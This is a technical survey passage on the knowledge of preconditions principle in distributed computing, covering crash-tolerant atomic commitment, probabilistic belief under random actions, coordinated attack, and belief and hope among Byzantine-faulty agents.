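MCK could handle only very small groups within the limit of ten minutes per run. For FloodSet, it checked every case with up to five agents and one case with six. Synthesis succeeded in every case with up to four agents but only some with five. Adding the message count reduced the limit for checking to four agents, and synthesis then succeeded in every case with up to three agents and some with four. For agreement at different times, synthesis worked with at most three agents. Some larger runs were still unfinished after two days.

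The paper therefore suggests using synthesis on a small group to form a hypothesis, checking it on a slightly larger group, and then proving it by hand for all sizes. The FloodSet result was found this way. The proof is needed because a pattern found in small groups is useful evidence but cannot establish what happens with a hundred agents.

### Learning from silence when agents may crash

Goren and Moses (2018) used the principle in *Silence* to reduce the number of messages that agents send. Their main example is atomic commitment, in which several databases must all carry out a transaction or all abandon it. Each agent votes 1 to commit or 0 to abort. All agents that decide must make the same decision. They may commit only if every vote is 1, and may abort only if some vote is 0 or some agent fails.

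The basic theorem implies that an agent that commits must know that every vote is 1. Most transactions succeed, so designers want agents to learn this with few messages in a "nice" run, where every vote is 1 and nobody crashes. Agents could save messages by using silence as a signal, but as in the maximum task, a silent agent may simply have crashed.

Goren and Moses remove this ambiguity with a group of at least t + 1 agents, which they call a silent choir. Suppose each member of the choir will send agent i a message in a given round unless it knows that a fact is true. At most t agents can crash, so if i hears from none of them, at least one member stayed silent because it knew the fact was true. Agent i then knows that the fact is true as well.

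They also prove that agents need something like a choir to learn each other's votes through silence. Suppose that i knows that j voted 1, although no message chain has reached i from j. Then there must be more than t agents in the set consisting of j, all the agents that are faulty in the run, and all those that a message chain from j had reached one round earlier. Otherwise, i would have the same local state in another possible run, where j voted 0 and crashed at the start, and every agent that would have noticed the difference crashed before telling anyone.

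Their protocol STEALTH uses a choir to commit in three rounds:

1. Every agent that votes 1 reports its vote to a coordinator. In a nice run, this takes n − 1 messages.
2. If the coordinator knows that every vote is 1, it informs t other agents. Together with the coordinator, they form a choir of t + 1.
3. Any choir member that didn't receive the messages it expected sends an error message to everyone. If an agent hears nothing in this round, it knows that every vote is 1 and commits.

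In a nice run, the agents send n + t − 1 messages in total, which Goren and Moses prove is the minimum. An earlier protocol by Guerraoui and Wang used the same number of messages but took n + 2t rounds. With 100 agents and at most ten crashes, both protocols use 109 messages, but STEALTH takes three rounds instead of 120. Deciding in two rounds requires at least tn messages, or 1,000 in this example, and Goren and Moses give a protocol that achieves this minimum.

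The savings apply only to nice runs. If something goes wrong, the agents send error messages and requests for clarification, and may have to run a consensus protocol. Relying on silence therefore means sending fewer messages in common cases and more in rare ones. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* extends the analysis to chains that combine messages and silences, and applies it to agents that must act in a fixed order.

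Designers of large databases also try to make the common case fast. Many services keep copies of their data in several parts of the world and use consensus to agree on the order of updates. *KCensus* (Burgelin, Murat and colleagues, 2026) designs the "fast paths" that let a machine commit an update quickly when there are no crashes or competing proposals. These systems are asynchronous, so a machine can't learn from another's silence, but they too must ensure that information survives t crashes.

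Suppose two possible runs could commit different updates, and the resulting global states differed in the local states of at most t machines. If those machines crashed, the remaining machines would have the same local states in both cases and couldn't determine which update to preserve. The two global states must therefore differ in the local states of more than t machines.

Burgelin and colleagues derive from this what a machine must know before it commits its own proposal. It must know that more than t machines have accepted the proposal and that, for any two machines that might make rival proposals, more than t machines hold evidence of what the machines common to both groups of acceptors accepted. The researchers prove these conditions are necessary and sufficient for a safe fast path. Their program then chooses the combination of knowledge requirements that gives the lowest delay for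 a particular network. In tests across Amazon's data centre regions with no rival proposals, the resulting system had up to 16% lower average delay than competing protocols.

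## Random choices and requirements that hold only with high probability

The theorems so far assume that actions are conscious, meaning that the agent's local state determines whether it performs them. Many agents choose at random instead. For example, machines competing for a shared resource can toss coins to decide which goes first, and a language model usually samples its next action. Other agents follow a fixed rule but can't control when they act.

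### Coin tosses and schedulers

Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, describe a system in which the basic theorem fails. Its single agent in effect tosses a fair coin at time 0. The agent performs α if the coin lands heads and a different action if it lands tails, so the system has two runs. "The agent is performing α" is a necessary condition for α. But the agent has the same local state at time 0 in both runs, and the condition is false in the tails run. So in the heads run, the agent performs α without knowing that it is doing so.

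In this example, the coin lands only as the agent acts. Randomness is a problem for the theorem only in such cases, where the agent's local state doesn't include the outcome when it acts. If the agent instead tosses the coin first, records the result, and acts on it one step later, its local state determines the action, so the action is conscious and the theorem applies.

An outside scheduler can have the same effect. In the asynchronous model of *Security in Asynchronous Interactive Systems* (2019), a scheduler chooses the order in which agents move. Suppose a program will print as soon as it gets a turn. While it waits, its local state is the same whether the scheduler is about to pick it or another program. Being picked now is a necessary condition for printing, but the program doesn't know that this condition holds.

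The unknown condition can also be one that a designer cares about. Suppose an operating system runs a program only while a certain file is free, and the program writes to the file whenever it runs. The file being free is then a necessary condition for writing, but the program may have no information about whether it is free. The program still writes only when the file is free, because the operating system checks. If running the program is a conscious action of the operating system, the basic theorem applies to the operating system instead, and it must know that the file is free.

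### Conditions that don't depend on the present choice

In the coin example, the condition concerns the choice the agent is making. Most conditions in specifications are settled before the agent acts. Whether a customer has enough money, for instance, is settled before the cash machine pays out. Zamir and Moses call a fact past-based if the history up to now settles whether it is true now. More exactly, if two runs are identical up to and including time t, a past-based fact has the same truth value in both at time t.

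An agent that acts at random must still know that every past-based necessary condition for its action holds. For example, if a machine may start printing only when the printer is free, and it tosses a coin to decide whether to start, it must still know that the printer is free when it starts.

1. Suppose the machine starts printing at (r,t), and take any point (r',t') that it cannot distinguish from (r,t).
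2. The machine has the same local state at both points, so its protocol gives printing the same chance at both, and this chance is above zero. The system therefore contains a run r'' that is identical to r' up to time t' and in which the machine starts printing at t'.
3. A free printer is a necessary condition for printing, so the printer is free at (r'',t').
4. Whether the printer is free is past-based, so it is also free at (r',t').
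5. The point (r',t') was an arbitrary choice, so the machine knows at (r,t) that the printer is free.

Step 2 requires that the coin could land either way at every point where the machine has that local state. A scheduler's choice may not meet this requirement. The operating system in the earlier example never runs the program while the file is busy, so there is no run r'' in which the program writes then. But if the scheduler could let an agent move whenever the agent has a given local state, the same argument applies to scheduled actions.

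Moses mentions variants of the principle for asynchronous systems and for protocols that leave agents a choice, but the original paper gives no proofs of them. Anyone applying the principle to such a system therefore has to check how the scheduler's choices relate to the condition.

### Alice and Bob fire together, usually

Some requirements can't be met in every run. If messages can get lost, for instance, two generals without a prior plan can't attack and also guarantee that neither attacks alone. A designer can instead require that a condition φ be true with probability at least p when agent i performs α, which Zamir and Moses call a probabilistic constraint.

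Their main example, adapted from one by Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle, has two agents who try to fire at the same moment. Alice starts with a variable called "go", which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it is 0, neither agent may fire. If it is 1, they should try to fire together, and the probability that both fire, given that Alice fires, must be at least 0.95. Each message gets lost with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and otherwise arrives in the same round.

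When "go" is 1, the agents follow this protocol:

1. In the first round, Alice sends Bob two messages.
2. In the second round, Bob replies "Yes" if he received at least one of them and "No" if he received neither.
3. In the third round, Alice fires whatever she has heard. Bob fires if he replied "Yes".

When "go" is 0, Alice sends nothing and doesn't fire. Bob receives nothing, so he doesn't fire either.

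Bob misses both of Alice's messages with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. So when Alice fires, Bob also fires with probability 0.99, and the protocol meets the requirement. But if Bob replies "No" and Alice receives the reply, she still fires, even though she is certain that Bob isn't firing.

An agent's degree of belief in a fact is the probability of that fact given the agent's local state. When Alice fires, she has one of three local states:

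| What Alice receives | Probability, given that she fires | Her belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0 |

If Alice receives nothing, she knows that Bob's reply got lost. The channel loses "Yes" and "No" equally often, so she learns nothing about which he sent, and her belief stays at 0.99.

Her average belief is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, which equals the probability that Bob fires when she does.

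Degrees of belief are defined only if every uncertain event has a probability. Suppose Bob receives neither of Alice's messages. Since "go" is 1 with probability 0.5, his degree of belief that Alice will fire is 0.005 / 0.505, or about 1%. If "go" had no probability, this number would be undefined, and Zamir and Moses would treat the runs where "go" is 0 and those where it is 1 as two separate systems. They also assume that agents always know the time and that there are finitely many runs, each with a positive probability.

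### Average belief equals the probability of success

The match between 0.99 and 0.99 is an instance of the main theorem in Zamir and Moses, which they describe as the probabilistic counterpart of the knowledge of preconditions principle. Let α be an action that agent i performs in at least one run and at most once in any run. Numbering or dating repeated actions ensures this, since "the third time i prints" can happen only once. Then, if φ satisfies an independence condition:

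The probability that φ is true when i performs α equals i's average degree of belief in φ when it performs α.

In symbols, μ(φ@α | α) = E(β_i(φ)@α | α). Here μ is the probability over runs, β_i(φ) is agent i's degree of belief in φ, "@α" means "at the moment i performs α", and E is the average over the runs in which i performs α.

The independence condition is that, once i's local state is fixed, whether i performs α has no bearing on how likely φ is. Formally, for every local state ℓ of agent i:

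P(φ and i performs α | ℓ) = P(φ | ℓ) × P(i performs α | ℓ).

Zamir and Moses prove that this is true in two common cases. If α is conscious, i either always performs it or never does in any given local state, so the choice gives no extra information. If φ is past-based, it is already true or false when i makes its random choice, and the probabilities of that choice depend only on i's local state.

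The proof groups runs by local state:

1. Take all the runs in which i performs α, and group them by i's local state when it does so. Each run belongs to exactly one group, because i performs α only once.
2. By independence, the proportion of a group in which φ is true is the probability of φ given that local state. This is i's degree of belief in φ in that state.
3. Weighting each group by its probability and adding up gives the overall probability that φ is true when i acts. The same sum is i's average belief.

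This is the law of total probability applied to local states. Like the original theorem, it follows quickly from the definitions. Michael Fischer and Lenore Zuck made a similar observation about average belief in 1988, but only for particular examples in which agents follow deterministic protocols. Zamir and Moses's theorem covers any condition and any protocol that meets their assumptions, including protocols designed without beliefs in mind.

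Without independence, the two sides can differ. When the agent in the coin example performs α, "the agent is performing α" is true with probability 1. But the agent's belief in it is only 0.5, because its local state doesn't include the result of the toss.

### Why an agent may act on a weak belief

By the theorem, a protocol meets a constraint with threshold p if and only if the agent's belief in the condition, averaged over the occasions when it acts, is at least p. The belief can fall below p on some occasions if it is high enough on others. Alice's certainty after a "Yes" offsets her lower belief in the rare cases when she fires after a "No".

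Suppose the law requires at least 99% of convictions to be correct. A court could meet this requirement while occasionally convicting someone it believes to be innocent. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt in each case rules this out. A designer who wants an agent to hold a strong belief every time it acts must therefore require that separately.

Alice can still do better by not acting on a weak belief. Zamir and Moses point out that if she doesn't fire when she receives a "No", the probability that Bob fires when she does rises from 0.99 to 0.99 / 0.991, or about 0.99899. She misses no chance to fire together with Bob, since he never fires after replying "No".

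If Alice also held her fire when she received nothing, she would fire only when certain that Bob was firing too, so the probability that Bob fires when she does would be 1. But when "go" is 1, they would fire together in only 89.1% of runs instead of 99%, and Bob would fire alone in 9.9%. These failures don't violate the constraint, which applies only when Alice fires.

An agent's belief must reach the threshold at least once, because otherwise the average would be too low, but it may do so very rarely. Suppose agent j has a bit that is 1 with probability 0.95, and the bit must be 1 with probability at least 0.95 when agent i performs α. Agent i always performs α, whatever message it receives, so it meets this requirement exactly.

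Now suppose j usually sends i the same message whether the bit is 0 or 1, but sends a special message in 1% of all runs, and only when the bit is 1. When i receives the special message, i is certain that the bit is 1. In the other 99% of runs, i's belief that the bit is 1 is 0.94 / 0.99, or about 0.9495, slightly below the threshold. Zamir and Moses use this construction to prove that the share of runs in which the agent's belief reaches the threshold can be as small as one likes.

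The converse holds if the independence condition does. If the agent's belief is at least p whenever it acts, then the condition is true with probability at least p when it acts, because the average of those beliefs can't be lower than all of them. Without independence, the converse can fail completely. In the coin example, let the condition be "the agent is not performing α". Just before the coin lands, the agent's belief in this condition is 0.5, so this belief meets a threshold of 0.5 every time the agent performs α, even though the condition is false every time.

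The same problem can arise when a condition concerns other agents' later behaviour. Suppose Alice tosses a coin to decide whether to warn Bob about a storm, and Bob will sail tomorrow only if he gets no warning. Messages always arrive. Before the toss, she believes with degree 0.5 that he will sail, but whenever she sends the warning, he stays at home. Her belief is accurate given her local state, but her choice changes the probability. If she records the result of the toss in her local state before acting, her belief reflects it, which restores independence.

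### How often a belief must be strong

Under the independence condition, if φ is very likely to be true when i performs α, then i usually believes φ strongly when it performs α. Specifically, Zamir and Moses show that if the probability of φ when i performs α is at least 1 − ε², then with probability at least 1 − ε, i's degree of belief in φ when it performs α is at least 1 − ε.

To see why, define the agent's doubt as 1 minus its degree of belief.

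1. By the main theorem, the agent's average belief when it acts is at least 1 − ε², so its average doubt is at most ε².
2. Suppose its doubt were greater than ε in more than a fraction ε of the runs in which it acts. Those runs alone would contribute more than ε × ε = ε² to the average.
3. This contradicts step 1. So its doubt is at most ε, and its belief at least 1 − ε, in at least a fraction 1 − ε of those runs.

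In the firing example, the guarantee is 0.99 = 1 − 0.1², so ε is 0.1. Under any protocol with this guarantee, when Alice fires, her belief must be at least 0.9 with probability at least 0.9. Under the protocol above, her belief reaches 0.9 with probability 0.991, well above the minimum. If the guarantee allows only one failure in a million, the agent's belief must be at least 0.999 with probability at least 0.999.

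The two numbers don't have to be equal. A guarantee of 1 − δε means that the agent's belief is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For instance, a guarantee of 0.99 also implies that the agent's belief is at least 0.5 in at least 98% of the runs in which it acts.

Zamir and Moses say that such an agent must "probably approximately know" the condition. If the guaranteed probability is 1, then ε is 0, and the agent's belief in the condition must be 1 whenever it acts. Since every run in their model has a positive probability, a belief of 1 means that the condition is true at every point the agent can't distinguish from the actual one, which is the definition of knowledge. The result is then the original principle, extended to random actions that satisfy the independence condition.

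### Coordinated attack against an adversary

Alice and Bob succeed so easily because their messages get lost at random. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch studied a harder problem in 1996, in which an adversary chooses which messages get lost. If the adversary stops both of Alice's messages, she fires alone every time.

In their version, each agent starts with 0 or 1, exchanges messages for R synchronised rounds, and then decides on 0 or 1. If any agent starts with 0, all must decide 0. If all start with 1 and every message arrives, all must decide 1. The probability that the agents disagree must be at most ε, whatever the adversary does. The adversary also chooses the starting values, but cannot see the agents' coin tosses.

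Varghese and Lynch's algorithm works as follows:

1. In the first round, one agent picks a random key k from 1 to R, with equal probabilities, and attaches it to its messages.
2. Each agent keeps track of its information level, which starts at 0 and becomes 1 once the agent has heard from all the others, directly or indirectly. After that, its level is always one more than the lowest level it knows another agent to have reached.
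3. After R rounds, an agent decides 1 if it knows that everyone started with 1, knows the key, and has a level of at least k. Otherwise it decides 0.

If every message arrives, all the agents reach level R, so they all decide 1 when they all started with 1. The adversary can make their levels differ by at most one, so the agents disagree only if the key equals the higher of the two levels, which has probability 1/R. If the adversary could see the key, it could stop messages at the right time to make the agents disagree.

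*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr, Rajsbaum and a co-author, June 2026) showed that an agent has level n when it knows the starting values through exactly n layers of "knows". At level 1, the agent knows everyone's starting value but doesn't know that everyone else does. At level 2, it knows that everyone knows the starting values, but knows nothing deeper. The algorithm is therefore a knowledge-based program, in which the random key sets how deep an agent's knowledge must be before it decides 1.

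This explains which knowledge requirements remain when agents may disagree with small probability. An agent may never decide 1 unless everyone started with 1. This condition depends only on the past and allows no exceptions, so the agent must know that it is true before deciding 1. If the agents also had to agree in every run, they could decide 1 only together, which would require common knowledge. Allowing a small probability of disagreement means that nested knowledge of some finite depth is enough.

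The probabilities here are not degrees of belief, because the adversary's choices have no probabilities and an agent therefore can't calculate how likely it is that a message got lost. One could apply the theorem about average belief separately to each choice the adversary might make, but the agents don't know which one it made.

The 2026 paper also settles how small the probability of disagreement can be. Varghese and Lynch had proved that no algorithm can get it below 1/(R + 1) for every choice by the adversary. The new bound is 1/R, which their algorithm achieves. The argument again uses indistinguishable runs. With two agents who both start with 1, it can go as follows:

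1. If every message arrives, both agents decide 1 with probability 1.
2. Suppose only the last message to Alice gets lost. Bob can't tell the difference, so he still decides 1 with probability 1. Alice must then decide 1 with probability at least 1 − ε, or they would disagree too often.
3. Now suppose the last message to Bob gets lost as well. Alice can't distinguish this from step 2, so her probability is still at least 1 − ε. The same reasoning with the names exchanged gives the same result for Bob.
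4. Losing the whole last round therefore lowers each agent's probability of deciding 1 by at most ε. Repeating this for all R rounds shows that, if no messages arrive, each agent still decides 1 with probability at least 1 − Rε.
5. But an agent that receives no messages must decide 0, since the other may have started with 0. So 1 − Rε can't be more than 0, and ε must be at least 1/R.

The agents therefore need 100 rounds to reduce the probability of disagreement to 1%. Alice and Bob reached 1% with two messages in a single round because each message had an independent 90% chance of arriving.

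The result also depends on the adversary's power to stop every message. The paper considers a weaker adversary that must let at least one message through in each round. The lower bound then falls to c/3^R for some constant c, so it no longer rules out a probability of disagreement that shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Varghese and Lynch's algorithm still works against this adversary, but it may no longer be the best possible.

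## Agents that may be faulty without knowing it

The cash machine from the earlier example can pay Alice once the bank approves her withdrawal. This assumes that the approval recorded in the machine's memory is real. If some possible runs include a fault that corrupts the memory, the machine may have a record of an approval the bank never sent.

An agent with a crash failure stops, but a Byzantine agent may also break its protocol, lie to other agents, perceive events that never happened and remember actions that it never took, all without noticing. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019) extended the framework of runs and systems to such agents. At most f of the n agents become faulty in any run, and an agent is correct at a point if it has not malfunctioned so far.

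An agent's local state normally determines both what it knows and what its protocol lets it do, so a model of faulty agents has to explain how an agent could act arbitrarily. In this model, the environment carries out the faulty actions and writes false entries into the agent's local state. As Kuznets explains, the agent keeps its knowledge but loses control of its actions. The definition of knowledge stays the same, but the modeller can no longer assume that a message in an agent's record was sent by another agent.

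### Why the agent cannot know that an event happened

Suppose that at least one agent may become faulty, that a fault can give agent i any false experience, and that the other agents may stay inactive for any length of time. Kuznets and colleagues showed that i then never knows that a particular event really happened or that it is itself correct. The proof formalises the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment, in which a brain receives all its experiences from a machine.

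1. Take any point (r,t). Agent i's local state there may contain a record of the event, such as the bank's approval.
2. Consider another run r' in which nothing really happens to any agent, but a malfunction in i produces the same entries in its local state, one after another.
3. Only i is faulty in r', so r' respects the limit on faulty agents and belongs to the system.
4. Agent i has the same local state at (r',t) as at (r,t). At (r',t) the event has not happened and i is not correct. So at (r,t) i does not know that the event happened or that it is correct itself.

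The argument applies even if every agent in r works perfectly, because it requires only that a fault be possible. *The Persistence of False Memory* (Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets, 2020) proves the same result even for agents with perfect clocks.

Agent i still knows what its own records contain, and from them it can sometimes know that it is faulty. If it has a record of an action that its protocol did not permit at the time, either it broke its protocol or the record is false, and both are malfunctions. But the absence of such a record doesn't prove that the agent is correct.

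All this depends on which runs the system contains, as does the light switch's knowledge that the lamp is shining. If agents can crash but never have false memories, the system contains no run like r' and the proof fails at step 2.

Now suppose the bank's rule is that the machine may pay only if the bank has approved, even when the machine is malfunctioning. By the knowledge of preconditions principle, the machine must know that the bank has approved before it pays. It never knows this, because a fault can produce the same record as a genuine approval. A program that pays in response to a genuine approval would also pay in response to the false record, so the machine can never pay. Even a program that never pays does not satisfy this rule, since a Byzantine machine may hand out money whatever its program is.

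### Belief relative to correctness

Designers therefore usually place requirements only on correct agents. The bank's rule becomes "a correct machine pays only if the bank has approved". In general, if φ must be true whenever a correct agent i acts, then the weaker fact "if i is correct, then φ" must be true whenever i acts. The principle suggests that i must know this weaker fact, which is the definition of belief relative to correctness:

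B_i φ = K_i(correct_i → φ).

This notion involves no probabilities, so it is not a degree of belief. It is close to the notion used earlier for simultaneous agreement among agents that may crash or omit messages. Van der Meyden's general model of failures also covers corrupted messages and local states.

The basic theorem does not directly apply here, because a faulty agent's local state doesn't determine what it does. Fruzsa, Kuznets and Schmid (2021), in *Fire!*, give a separate proof that relies on agents' records of their own actions. For the cash machine, it goes as follows:

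1. Suppose a correct machine has paid. Its local state contains a record of the payment.
2. Take any point that the machine cannot distinguish from this one and at which it is also correct. The same record exists there, and it is accurate because the machine is correct. So the machine has paid there too.
3. By the bank's rule, the bank has approved the withdrawal there.
4. The approval is therefore real at every indistinguishable point at which the machine is correct. So the machine believes that the bank has approved.

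The machine can attain this belief, unlike knowledge. The run in which it registers an approval the bank never gave no longer matters, because the machine is not correct in that run. A correct agent's beliefs are always true, so a correct machine that pays when it believes the bank has approved obeys the rule. A faulty machine may have false beliefs and pay without approval. The new rule doesn't forbid this, so the bank needs other protection against malfunctions.

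Every agent believes that it is correct, because "if I am correct, then I am correct" is always true. An agent that discovers it is faulty believes every statement φ, because "if I am correct, then φ" is true whenever the agent is faulty.

*Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (2026) studies a related problem, in which agents pass on values that may contain errors. The paper uses a simpler notion of belief, but again an agent can have a correct belief without knowing that it is correct.

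### Hope and the content of a message

Belief allows for an agent's own faults, but other agents may also lie. Suppose Bob tells Alice that a pump has overheated, and the protocol allows agents to say this only if they believe it. If Bob is correct, he believes that the pump has overheated. If he is faulty, he could have sent the message whatever he believed. Alice can therefore conclude only that if Bob is correct, then he believes it. Kuznets and colleagues call this state hope:

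H_j φ = correct_j → B_j φ.

So an agent needs belief before it acts, and a message from another agent conveys hope. Strictly speaking, Alice only believes that Bob hopes the pump has overheated, because she may have imagined his message.

Hope is weaker than belief. A faulty agent trivially hopes everything, including contradictions, while a correct agent hopes only what is true and so never hopes a contradiction. *A New Hope* (van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and Kuznets, 2022) therefore defines "i is correct" as "i does not hope a contradiction". This definition gives hope a standard modal logic, which makes it easier to use existing tools for automated reasoning.

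Kuznets generalises the idea to other kinds of speakers. For each kind, the listener asks what the speaker must know to send the message. In a puzzle by the logician Raymond Smullyan, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. One islander says of himself and a companion, "At least one of us two is a knave." By the principle, a knave could say this only if he knew it was false, but it can't be false if he is a knave. So the speaker is a knight, his statement is true, and his companion is the knave.

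### Why f + 1 direct confirmations are enough

Suppose f + 1 different agents each tell Alice that they saw the pump overheat. At most f agents are faulty, so at least one sender is correct. That sender believes the report, and a correct agent's beliefs are true, so the pump has overheated. Alice can therefore believe it. With only f reports, every sender might be faulty.

This assumes that a correct agent can tell who sent each message. The fact must also be stable, or it could become false while the messages are in transit. If Alice herself sees the pump overheat, she needs no confirmation, because her belief is already conditional on her being correct.

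Counting reports is not enough when agents relay what others have told them. Suppose f = 2 and three agents tell Alice that the pump has overheated, but they all heard it from Victor. If Victor lied, all three reports are false even though only one agent lied.

Without faults, Alice can learn of an event elsewhere through any message chain that starts with an observer of the event. With Byzantine agents, she needs a reliable chain, in which every agent, including the observer, is still correct when it sends its message. To see why, suppose every chain from the event to Alice includes an agent that is faulty when it sends its message. In another possible run, the event never happens, but the faulty agents send the same messages toward Alice. Alice is correct and has the same local state in both runs, so she can't believe the event happened.

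### Multipedes

A reliable chain in the actual run may still not be enough, because Alice can't tell which agents are faulty. To believe that the event happened, she needs a reliable chain from it in every run that fits her local state and in which she is correct, though the chain may differ from run to run. Kuznets and colleagues call this pattern a multipede. It plays the role that centipedes play for ordered actions among agents without faults.

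Every multipede must also meet a condition that allows for further faults. If b agents have already disrupted the chains leading to Alice, any f − b of the other agents, not counting Alice, could be faulty too. Whichever agents these are, there must still be a chain to Alice from someone who observed the event, and it must avoid all f agents. So if no faults have occurred and Alice did not see the event herself, at least f + 1 agents must have observed it, because otherwise all the observers might be liars.

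This condition is necessary but not always sufficient, as an example with f = 2 shows. Two investigators each send a report to Claire through three aides. One of each investigator's aides is faulty and delivers a false report, so Claire receives four matching true reports and two false ones. But if both investigators were faulty instead, even the four matching reports could be false.

Whether Claire can rule this out depends on the protocol. If both investigators were faulty, all six aides would have to be correct. Suppose, however, that one of the false reports is one that no correct aide would have sent, whatever its investigator had told it. Claire can then conclude that the aide who sent it is faulty, which leaves at most one other faulty agent. The four matching reports come from two investigators through four different aides, so one faulty agent cannot have corrupted all of them, and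 Claire can believe them.

Kuznets and colleagues conjecture that every sufficient condition for a multipede depends on the protocol. Checking the definition directly is also impractical, because an agent would have to examine every run compatible with its local state.

### Independent chains and the detection of faulty agents

*A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Schlögl and Schmid, 2023) gives a test that an agent can apply to its own records. A message counts as evidence for φ only if, under the protocol, a correct agent would never send it without believing φ. A relayed message must also identify its route. For example, if Bob tells Alice that Victor reported the overheating, Alice can believe that Bob hopes that Victor hopes that the pump has overheated. Schlögl and Schmid call such a route a hope chain.

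Let F be the set of agents that Alice believes to be faulty. Alice can believe a stable fact if more than f − |F| hope chains for it reach her, and these chains avoid F and have no agents in common. Assuming that Alice is correct, at most f − |F| faulty agents lie outside F. Each of them can spoil only one chain, because the chains share no agents. So at least one chain consists entirely of correct agents, and its message is true.

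Identifying faulty agents therefore reduces the number of chains that Alice needs. She starts with agents that have sent her a message no correct agent could send. She also includes any agent that tells her it is faulty, because a correct agent would never say so. She then looks for chains that report other agents' faults, and repeats the search whenever F grows.

For example, suppose f = 3 and Alice has caught one faulty agent. She needs three independent chains to believe that a second agent is faulty. Once she has them, she needs only two independent chains to believe that a third agent is faulty, or that the pump has overheated. Schlögl and Schmid prove that this procedure finishes after a bounded number of steps if there are finitely many agents and Alice's history is finite. Their test can miss beliefs that a particular protocol would justify, but it never leads a correct agent to a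 false belief.

### Firing when one of three agents may be faulty

Acting together is harder than learning about an event, because each agent also depends on what the others will come to believe. Fruzsa and colleagues study a task called Firing Rebels with Relay, a simplified version of a building block used in fault-tolerant clock synchronisation. Any agent may observe an event called START and perform an action called FIRE. The agents need not fire at the same moment, but they must meet three requirements:

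- **Correctness:** once 2f + 1 or more agents have learned that some correct agent observed START, every correct agent must fire sooner or later.
- **Unforgeability:** a correct agent fires only if START occurred at a correct agent.
- **Relay:** if a correct agent fires, all correct agents eventually fire.

If agents can fail only by crashing, each agent can fire and notify the others as soon as it observes START or hears about it. With Byzantine agents, a single false notification would make everyone fire.

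Unforgeability requires that, before it fires, a correct agent believe that START occurred at a correct agent. Relay requires it also to believe that every other agent will eventually hope the same. The second condition uses hope because no agent can predict what a faulty agent will believe. Fruzsa and colleagues give an example in which a natural rule, firing as soon as both conditions are true, fails.

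Alice, Bob and Carol are agents, at most one of whom may be faulty. A correct agent that observes START notifies the other two. An agent that hasn't observed START needs two independent reports before it can believe that START occurred. In the actual run, Carol is faulty. Alice and Bob both observe START and notify everyone. Carol falsely tells Alice that she observed it too, but sends nothing to Bob.

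1. Alice assumes that she is correct, so at most one of the other two is faulty. Both say they observed START, so whichever of them is correct really did observe it. Alice therefore believes that every correct agent will believe that START occurred, and she fires.
2. Bob has observed START and heard from Alice, but not from Carol. As far as he can tell, Alice may be faulty and may have notified only him. In that case, Carol is correct but receives only Bob's report, which is not enough to convince her. So Bob can't believe that every correct agent will believe that START occurred, and he never fires.

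Alice and Bob are both correct, but only Alice fires, which violates relay. Her mistake is to ignore what Bob needs in order to fire.

Fruzsa and colleagues prove that before a correct agent fires, it must believe that START has occurred at a correct agent and that there is eventual common hope of this fact. Eventual common hope means that every agent will eventually hope both that START has occurred and that eventual common hope of it holds. If agents fire once they believe both things, they satisfy unforgeability and relay. In the example, Alice lacks the required belief because Carol may have told Bob nothing, so Alice should not fire on these messages alone.

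Agents must also believe that START has already occurred, because they might be able to predict it. If START is certain to reach everyone eventually, there is eventual common hope from the beginning, but firing before START would violate unforgeability.

With at least 3f + 1 agents, a system that solves the task needs only one level of hope, because the others follow:

1. Suppose that every agent will eventually hope that START has occurred at a correct agent. At least 2f + 1 agents never fail, so each of them will eventually believe it.
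2. By the correctness requirement, all correct agents eventually fire.
3. A correct agent fires only if it believes that START has occurred and that everyone will eventually hope so. Every agent will therefore eventually hope this too, which adds another level.
4. Repeating the argument gives every further level, and so eventual common hope.

With one possible fault, this requires four agents, one more than in the example. In *Agents' Knowledge and Its Limits in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, Fruzsa (2024) concludes that any solution to the task involves this kind of hope, much as agreement involves forms of common knowledge when agents can fail only by crashing or losing messages.

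The network must also provide enough independent routes. *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (2023) analyses firing problems using groups of agents from which at least k paths lead to every agent outside the group. The paths to a given agent must share no agent except that one.

### Repairing faulty agents

All these methods assume that at most f agents are faulty. If more than f become faulty, f + 1 of them can confirm a false report, and the protocols usually guarantee nothing. Designers of critical systems therefore also try to detect faulty agents, repair them and restore their local states, for example by replacing an agent's memory with a version that most other agents support.

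van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues (2024), in *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems*, developed a logic for checking whether the specification of such a repair has the intended effects. In their opening example, two agents each see only their own bit. Agent a's bit is 0, and a is correct if b's bit is 0 but faulty if it is 1. Agent a can't see b's bit, so it doesn't know whether it is correct. If a repair then makes a correct whenever b's bit is 1, and all agents are certain of this, a is correct in both cases and knows that it is.

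This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility result, because the example leaves out runs in which the repair fails or agent *a* merely imagines it. *A priori Belief Updates as a Method for Agent Self-Recovery* (2023) uses a model that allows for such doubts. In it, the situations an agent considers possible need not include the actual one, so no agent can be sure it is free of faults.

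## Knowledge as a precondition in planning and as a norm in philosophy

Two older ideas resemble the knowledge of preconditions principle and have similar names. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI planning have studied "knowledge preconditions", meaning what an agent must know to be able to carry out an action. Philosophers have debated a "knowledge norm of action", under which people should base their actions only on what they know. Moses's theorem concerns what an agent must know given that its actions never violate a requirement, rather than ability or good reasons.

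### Three people and a safe

AI planning is the study of programs that work out sequences of actions for reaching a goal. Robert Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action*, observed that most of these programs assumed complete knowledge of the situation. An agent with incomplete knowledge must also check whether it has the information its plan needs and work out how to get whatever is missing.

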